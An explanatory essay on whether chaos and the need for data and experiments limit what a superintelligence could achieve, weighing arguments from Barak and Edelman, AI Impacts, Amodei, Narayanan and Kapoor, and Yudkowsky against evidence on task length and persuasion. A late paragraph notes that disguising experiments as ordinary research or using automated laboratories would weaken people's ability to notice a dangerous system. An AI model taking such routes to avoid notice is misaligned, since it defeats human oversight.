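People also live among chaotic systems and depend on predictions, yet they have sent astronauts to the Moon and eradicated smallpox by finding the parts of the world that are regular enough to exploit. The premises used to argue that a superintelligence couldn't achieve much would seem to show, wrongly, that people can't either.

This objection refutes the claim that chaos makes great achievements impossible, but not Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim that some skills have ceilings. They can accept that people have found many regularities and still ask how many useful ones are left. A superintelligence would have few left to find if people have already found nearly all of them, but if people have found only a small share, it could achieve far more than they have without predicting anything chaotic.

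Chaos theory can't establish how much remains to be discovered. Anyone who argues that little remains would have to explain why human science and engineering, including weather forecasting, are still advancing.

### Beating a rival without knowing everything

An intelligent system competing with people doesn't have to reach the limit of what can be predicted, because outperforming them may be enough. A human pinball champion who never tired and could play in every tournament at once would win nearly all of them without predicting any more bounces than before.

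Even a tiny advantage in prediction can be decisive if the system can use it often enough. Suppose a trader wins 52% of her bets, each of which gains or loses her one dollar. After 10,000 independent bets, she expects to be \$400 ahead, and her chance of failing to make money is about three in 100,000. After only 11 bets, her chance of coming out ahead is about 55%.

When even the best predictions are not very accurate, a more intelligent system has much less of an advantage over a rival in rare, important decisions than in frequent, small ones. A system that thinks faster can also make more decisions in a given time, but not if it takes years to find out whether each one was right.

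An advantage in intelligence can be too small to overcome an advantage in resources. Even a perfect Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. People currently control the factories, laboratories and armies, which gives them a large advantage. But companies are giving AI systems more access to money, computers and equipment, so that advantage may shrink without the AI having to compete for these resources.

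### Strategy or checkable work?

Barak and Edelman make a more specific version of the ceiling argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They distinguish work that others can evaluate on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design, from long-term strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until they have been tried. They argue that the best possible forecast takes more skill and data the further ahead it reaches. But beyond some point, chaos makes detailed forecasts useless, and a sophisticated agent can't do better than simple rules of thumb. They conclude that extra intelligence should help an engineer much more than a chief executive.

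Barak and Edelman imagine two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, who can explain how each decision would improve something measurable, such as market share. The other has an AI chief executive whose strategy has no short justification, like a chess move that makes sense only after a program has examined an enormous tree of replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that the second firm would have a large advantage, because such strategies are less useful in a world full of surprises. They argue that people aided by short-term AI could compete with an AI that has long-term plans, not that such an AI is impossible.

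Their evidence includes scores from Swedish army entrance tests, on a scale where the average is 5 and the standard deviation 2.

| Occupation (men) | Average cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Parliamentarians | 6.4 | 802 |
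| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman point out that the people who make long-range decisions score lower than doctors but often earn more. This is weak evidence about returns to intelligence, because medical schools select applicants largely by academic results, while boards and voters also look for charisma and connections. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, which is the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence mattered less as more people became involved. The data also cover only the range of human ability, so they can't show what a system far outside that range could do.

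AI Impacts published the ceiling argument but rejects Barak and Edelman's conclusion. It agrees that extra intelligence brings smaller gains in chaotic domains, but says that finding good rules of thumb and learning when to use them can be very difficult. It also says that people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. The gap between people and a superintelligence may therefore be smaller than many expect without being close to zero.

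A long-term strategy may also need less foresight than the chess comparison suggests. A firm can build up savings, skilled staff and reliable suppliers because these help in almost any future, then decide how to use them as events unfold. An AI chief executive could do the same, and could plan in short, measurable steps as a human one would. The firm with the human chief executive has to wait for her to understand and approve the AI's advice, which delays its decisions in a fast-moving market.

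### Longer tasks since 2022

AI systems have become much better at long tasks since Barak and Edelman wrote. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours, about the longest that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

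These results rule out the idea that AI systems can handle only short tasks. They test Barak and Edelman's claim only partly, because most of the tasks involve software. An agent can run code within seconds, read the error message, and restore an earlier version if a change fails, so it can complete a 16-hour task through hundreds of small corrections without forecasting anything 16 hours ahead. The finished program also either passes or fails its tests, which makes the task short-term by Barak and Edelman's definition, however long it takes.

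The progress even fits part of their view. In 2022 they observed that reinforcement learning had worked well only in games and other simple settings, and that goals people can grade suit AI training much better than long-term strategy does. Developers have since used reinforcement learning heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A closer test of the claim about strategy would have AI systems and AI-assisted managers run similar small businesses for several years, with irreversible decisions and competitors who respond.

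Evidence on persuasion challenges these limits more directly. Barak and Edelman doubted that superior intelligence would help much with manipulating people, and compared it to talking a child out of a toy. AI Impacts likewise thought the ceiling on persuasion might be fairly low, partly because nobody could simulate a particular person's brain well enough to test messages on it. But Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A persuader doesn't need to simulate a person's brain if it knows which arguments tend to work on people in general and can adjust to each reply. The result still doesn't show that an AI could talk people into anything, since many people are already willing to give to charity.

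### What else limits the returns to intelligence?

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that chaos is a limit but expects enormous returns to intelligence anyway. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he lists five things that can hold back even a very powerful AI:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
- the need for data, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but few experiments that could decide between them
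- intrinsic complexity, including chaos, which would let a powerful AI predict the motion of three orbiting bodies only slightly further ahead than people can
- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the need for consent
- the laws of physics

Amodei thinks intelligence can gradually get around most of these limits, for example by inventing faster experiments, but not the laws of physics. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

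The predicted tenfold acceleration in medicine depends on laboratories and hospitals as much as on intelligence. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of which are spent on experiments and trials. A system that did all the other work instantly would still need six years. To finish in one year, it would also have to fit the experimental work into that year, by running more of it in parallel or needing less of it.

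Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think there are relatively few real-world cognitive tasks in which human limitations let AI far surpass people, as it did in chess. In many others, they expect that people already perform close to the best possible level and that most of the remaining error comes from randomness in the events. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

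These predictions are useful because researchers can test them. The donation results count against the broad claim that people are already near the limit of persuasive ability, though giving to charity is not clearly against the giver's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. An extremely capable system may still have little effect on the world if people decide what it can control.

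### Can simulation replace experiments?

The longest-running version of this dispute is about how much a superintelligence could work out by thought alone. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as one possible theory by the third frame. Thinking of a theory is much easier than confirming it. For an apple near the ground, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by no more than about a billionth, which is far too little to see in a webcam image about a thousand pixels high. No observer, however intelligent, could tell from those frames which theory is right.

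A simulator has the same problem when it needs a fact that someone must first measure, such as the friction of a particular floor. It can do much better where scientists already know the laws. Quantum mechanics determines how molecules react, so a powerful enough computer could in principle predict a reaction that no chemist has tried. But the calculation may be too large, because an exact description of $n$ quantum particles with two possible states each takes up to $2^n$ numbers, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 particles. Chemists use approximations that work well for many molecules. A superintelligence might find better ones, but it would still need experiments to learn where they fail.

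Protein research offers some support to both sides. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of many proteins accurately enough to save months of laboratory work. It learned to do so from roughly 170,000 structures that researchers had determined by experiment over several decades. Once these expensive data existed, computation could replace many further experiments of the same kind.

An intelligent system could also learn much more from each experiment. Suppose one compound in a million has a certain effect, and nothing is known about which. Testing the compounds one at a time takes about 500,000 tests on average. A laboratory that can test mixtures could combine half of the remaining compounds each time, see whether the mixture works, and find the right one in 20 tests. A researcher who didn't think of using mixtures would run about 25,000 times as many tests as necessary. No system,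 however intelligent, could guarantee success with fewer than 20 yes-or-no results, but a simulation that reliably ruled out all but a thousand compounds would reduce the number to ten.

Some experiments are slow for reasons that better design can't remove. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Much of the time in between was spent testing whether it was safe and effective, which meant vaccinating thousands of people and waiting to see who fell ill. A system that could predict the result would save that time only if regulators had good reason to trust its predictions, and they would first need to see its predictions checked against a record of trials.

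The dispute affects how people might control a dangerous system. If a superintelligence needed many physical experiments to develop a new technology, it would need equipment, materials and people or robots to do the work. That would give others a chance to notice and refuse to help. This protection would be weaker if the experiments looked like ordinary research, or if companies had already connected the system to automated laboratories.

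### Evidence that would separate the positions

Forecasting records could show how close people are to the limit of prediction. If AI systems keep getting better at forecasting wars, elections and prices several months ahead, people weren't near the limit. If much more capable systems all level off at about the accuracy of the best human teams, Narayanan and Kapoor's view becomes more likely, at least for those questions. In medicine, researchers could publish AI systems' predictions of trial results in advance and count how often they were right. Consistent success on new kinds of drug would suggest that simulation can replace more experiments than sceptics expect.

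It is harder to measure how many useful regularities remain undiscovered. Some past cases, such as the unexpected success of neural networks at forecasting the weather, suggest that people miss a lot. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took about another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. But these are famous successes, so they are weak evidence of how often an overlooked regularity turns out to be useful.

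A fairer test would train an AI system only on what scientists knew up to some past date, such as 1990, and see which later discoveries it could make. If it quickly made many that took people decades, a lack of intelligence was holding science back, but if it mostly needed measurements that nobody had yet made, a lack of data was the tighter limit. The training records would have to be free of later knowledge. The test could also count only discoveries that people eventually made, so it would underestimate how much they had missed.
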